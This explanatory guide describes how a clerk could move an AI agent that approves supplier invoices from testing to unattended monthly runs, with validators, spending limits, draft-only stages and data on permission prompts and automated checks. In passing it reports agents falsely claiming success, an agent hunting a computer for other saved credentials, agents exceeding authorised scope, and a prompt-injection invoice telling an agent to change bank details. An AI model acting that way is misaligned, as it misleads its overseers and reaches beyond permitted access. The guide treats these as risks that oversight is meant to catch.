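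Retesting means processing the same test invoices again in the test copy after any change to the software, the model or the skill. The clerk may not hear about every change in time, but a short script can compare the accounting program's version number with the one she last tested and cancel the run if they differ. She may have no such number for the model, so she could run the tests the day before each monthly run. A dozen test invoices would take about 40 minutes at the speed of the agent that retrieved medical reports in Brazil.

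### "I would notice a failure"

Some failures are hard to notice because they produce no error message. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, a Microsoft blog post by Komma, Kim and colleagues (2026), describes one. A customer asked a shop's support agent to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier. The agent promised a full refund, although the policy in its instructions set a $5 fee after two hours. The system logged no error and the response time was normal. Other runs in the same week contained the same mistake.

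An agent can also skip a step without triggering an error. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) gives the example of a retail assistant that recommends changing an order before checking whether the order is eligible. The clerk's agent could similarly skip comparing the amounts. To make the comparison visible, she can have the agent enter both amounts in the spreadsheet, where a script can check them against the invoice and the order.

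Reading the agent's report is a weak check because people tend to accept what an automated system proposes (*automation bias*). Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such analyses often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the random assignment largely determined a choice that was supposed to be the analyst's. If the agent's report labels an invoice "matches, ready to approve", the clerk will probably agree. Showing her the two amounts without a verdict may make her more likely to compare them.

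Spot checks don't help much either. Suppose the agent wrongly approves two of forty invoices and the clerk checks five at random. The chance that her sample includes neither mistake is

(38/40) × (37/39) × (36/38) × (35/37) × (34/36) ≈ 76%

so she has only about a 24% chance of finding one. She would do better to pick the largest amounts and the newest suppliers, and leave the rest to a validator that checks every invoice.

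For the invoice workflow, the validator can be a script that reads the accounting program's own records after each run and confirms that:

- the number of invoices in the folder equals the number approved plus the number held;
- each approved amount equals the order amount plus any agreed freight;
- each approved invoice has exactly one line in the spreadsheet;
- no approved invoice number appears in an earlier month;
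- no supplier's record has changed.

*Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system from the software company Zep for managing skills. The system labels each outcome by the strength of its evidence. An outcome may have no evidence, only the agent's word, or independent confirmation from a tool, an authorised person or an external system. The clerk should count only independently confirmed runs when she decides whether to give the agent more freedom, because agents sometimes report success falsely, as they did in the *LegacyWorld* tests.

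A validator that runs after the agent cannot detect that the agent failed to start. If the computer is off on the first of the month, neither the agent nor the validator runs, and the clerk gets no message. A separate system should therefore warn her if no report arrives by a certain time.

### "I could undo a mistake"

The clerk can correct a cost centre or delete a line from the spreadsheet, but she can't unsend an email to a supplier and may never recover a payment that went to the wrong account.

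In a *draft-only stage*, the agent does all the work up to the irreversible step. It finds the order, compares the amounts, fills in the cost centre and leaves the invoice with the status "ready for approval". If the amounts don't match, it writes a message about the mismatch but doesn't send it. If the agent makes a mistake at this stage, the clerk loses only the time it takes to correct it.

Later, the agent can finish the harmless steps alone and ask for approval before it pays, sends or deletes anything. The request should show the supplier, the invoice amount, the order amount and the bank account, and the approval should cover only that invoice and amount. A general "yes, go ahead" is dangerous because the agent may apply it to something the clerk never saw.

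A delay between approval and payment can make an approval reversible. Many companies pay approved invoices in batches on a fixed day. If the agent approves invoices on Monday and the payments go out on Friday, the validator and the clerk have four days to withdraw a wrong approval.

The agent should also have its own account in the accounting program. If it uses the clerk's login, it can do everything she can, and the records won't show which of them approved an invoice. The account would need permission to read invoices and orders and to approve invoices up to a limit. It should not allow the agent to add suppliers, change bank details, delete records or change its own permissions. The agent's computer should hold no other saved passwords. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that failed to log in partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings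 for other credentials.

Limits on the amount and number of approvals cap the loss from mistakes that get past every other check. If the account can approve at most €1,000 per invoice and 50 invoices per run, a run can lose at most €50,000. A further limit of €20,000 per run cuts that by more than half. The limit per invoice also stops the agent if it misreads €412.00 as €41,200, and the limit on the number of invoices stops it if it gets into a loop. The accounting program or the bank has to enforce these limits, because the agent may overlook an instruction in the skill such as "never approve more than €1,000".

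Enforced limits also help against prompt injection. If an invoice contains a planted instruction to change the supplier's bank details and the agent follows it, the attempt fails because the agent's account can't change them. More capable models still need such limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

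### Approving actions or setting boundaries

Developers and researchers disagree about how often a person should have to approve an agent's actions. Requiring approval before every action seems safest, since nothing happens without consent. Critics say that people stop reading the requests, and that it is better to limit what the agent can do and check the results afterwards.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code support the critics. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts in the figures from March 2026 and 97% in those from August. Most of the prompts were presumably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want something different.

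Anthropic ran a more direct test, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the clerk's agent asked for permission five times per invoice, she would reach the fiftieth prompt on her tenth invoice, with thirty still to go.

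Adding the human testers to the automated check would have helped very little, because they refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that it let through. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses.

The experiment may underestimate careful users. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, while the clerk knows her suppliers and would have to explain a wrong payment. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product with the automated check. Its figures from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been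 doing different work.

The automated check has weaknesses too. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, for example because she had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

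Experienced users seem to move away from approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They apparently watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, which nobody can do during an unattended run.

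TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* reports that Anthropic uses the same study to argue against rules requiring manual approval of every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

Many developers want boundaries as well. In 59% of the survey answers about giving agents more autonomy in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers asked for agents with limits or agents whose actions people can observe or reverse. One developer wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every action. Developers who found monitoring more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand.

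Setting good boundaries is hard. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. No system fully achieved rules that take users little effort to write, have a precise form, and can be enforced by ordinary software without relying on an AI model's judgement. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could hardly inspect or control.

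An invoice can also be wrong and still fall within the boundaries. Approving a €900 invoice that is €100 above its order, for example, breaks no limit on amount, number or supplier. To catch the error, either code must compare the two amounts before the approval, or the validator must do so before payment day. The clerk's own approval is best saved for invoices that are large, new or on hold. She might see five such requests a month, few enough to read properly.

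### What the products allow on a schedule

Neither OpenAI's guide to using a computer and browser nor Anthropic's guide to recorded skills covers scheduled runs or explains what happens if the agent needs a confirmation at six in the morning when nobody is there. The clerk's company would have to find out in the test copy, for example by scheduling a run that includes a duplicate invoice.

OpenAI lets users choose which desktop apps and websites ChatGPT may use, and it keeps a list of apps they have chosen to always allow. The clerk may have added her email program to that list while she was watching, to avoid repeated prompts. She should review the list before she schedules anything, because the invoice workflow may not need email.

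Anthropic's Claude Code stops the model and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead. This is a sensible default, but it can leave an invoice half-processed, so the next run has to check what the last one completed.

Administrators can set Claude Code's default permission mode for the whole company or switch auto mode off. Auto mode was still optional on Enterprise plans in August, and Anthropic promised to email those plans' administrators before making it the default. Organisations on Team and Enterprise plans can share a skill with all their users, so a mistake in the clerk's skill could reach every department that uses it.

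Some products limit these choices. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, it asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. A workflow that needs one of those actions can't run unattended in that mode. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had the opposite problem, because they couldn't set any permissions for that browser. OpenAI may have changed both modes since June.

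Microsoft is further along in starting workflows automatically, which Skill Recorder and Copilot Studio both support. Its Foundry platform for building and running agents also proposes changes to an agent's skills after deployment.

### Skills revised from run records

The logs of past runs can show what a skill gets wrong. In November 2026, Komma and colleagues described Skill Optimization, a Foundry feature that drafts new or revised skills from such logs. It works in several steps:

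1. A model labels each run in a sample as acceptable or in need of improvement.
2. It compares runs with opposite labels and writes down lessons, each with a quotation from the log. The software drops any quotation that it can't find there, and any lesson left without one.
3. A planner decides which skills to change and keeps the changes small.
4. If the team has set up an evaluation, the system compares the revised agent with the current one on runs that it didn't learn from.
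5. After quality checks and a security scan, the system saves the revision as a fixed version that nobody can edit.

A revised skill goes into use only if the agent's developer attaches it, and the developer can go back to the previous version. For the invoice skill, the clerk should also approve any change to the rules, because the developer may not know where freight charges belong. Somebody technical should confirm that the new version works.

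Komma and colleagues report that the learned skills improved agents by an average of 9.2 percentage points in Microsoft's internal tests. When a team has no evaluation, the system writes its own scoring rules. These were directionally correct in 31 of 35 runs, so a reviewer can't rely on them alone. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the optimizer that proposes these changes was still in preview in November.

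In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) from MIT and Microsoft found smaller gains with a simpler method. They had GPT-5.4 write skills from records of earlier runs and tested the skills on 514 customer- and employee-support tasks. The agent succeeded 48.9% of the time without a skill, and the best kind of skill raised this by 3.8 percentage points. When they gave GPT-5.4 the same records without indicating which runs had succeeded, the gain fell to 1.0 point, which could be chance.

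The clerk's company would often be in that second position, because a silent failure looks like a success in the log. If the agent has approved mismatched invoices for three months without anyone noticing, a model that searches the logs for habits worth keeping could find this one in every log and write it into the skill. Each run's record should therefore include the validator's result before anyone uses the records to revise the skill.

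A revision can do harm even when the records are right. Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, an article on another method for improving skills, warns that skills tend to grow longer with each rewrite and that a reasonable-looking change can make results worse without anyone noticing. As The Decoder's *Microsoft's SkillOpt boosts GPT-5.5 by using nothing but a trained Markdown file* explains, SkillOpt accepts a change only if the agent then does better on a separate set of tasks. It also limits how much can change at once. The clerk can likewise accept a revision only if the agent then does better on her test invoices, provided she doesn't show them to the model that writes the revision.

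### Legal duties for high-risk uses

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and approving suppliers' invoices isn't a high-risk use. The workflow could be high-risk if the clerk instead recorded how she shortlists job applicants or decides whether a person gets credit. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover.

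### From the first test to a monthly schedule

The clerk can introduce these measures in stages, giving the agent more freedom as confirmed results accumulate. The amounts and periods in the table are examples, and a company with larger invoices would choose others.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the clerk does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy, attended | Approve made-up invoices | Reads the skill and runs the ordinary and awkward tests | Every test gives the correct result three times in a row |
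| Real invoices, drafts only, attended (one month) | Prepare approvals from its own account | Decides on each invoice before she sees the agent's draft | She has explained every disagreement and corrected the skill |
| Drafts only, supervised (two months) | Prepare approvals and messages | Answers questions, then releases the approvals and messages | The validator finds no errors |
| Limited approvals, supervised (three months) | Approve matching invoices up to €500 from known suppliers | Handles the rest and reads the validator's report before payment day | No wrong approvals and no false reports |
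| Monthly schedule, unattended | The same, up to 50 invoices and €20,000 per run | Handles held invoices and reads the validator's report before payment day | The schedule stops after any error or untested change |

The month when she decides first takes extra time because she and the agent both do the work. But it is the only stage where the agent can't influence her decisions, so it gives the fairest comparison. If they disagree on three of forty invoices, she may find that the agent made two mistakes and she made one.

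By the time the schedule starts, the agent will have handled about 240 real invoices over six months. Even if it made no mistakes, its true error rate could be just over 1%, and possibly higher because the invoices came in only six batches. The limits therefore stay after the schedule starts. At €500 per invoice, a mistake would be annoying but affordable, and the four days before payment give her time to catch it.

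Emails to suppliers should stay in draft for longer than approvals, because she can withdraw an approval before the payment date but has no such window once an email is sent. Messages to colleagues are less risky, so the agent could send those itself once its drafts have needed no changes for a few months.

If the script finds a new version of the accounting program on the first of the month, it cancels the run and alerts the clerk. She then runs the test invoices, supervises that month's real ones, and switches the schedule back on for the next month.
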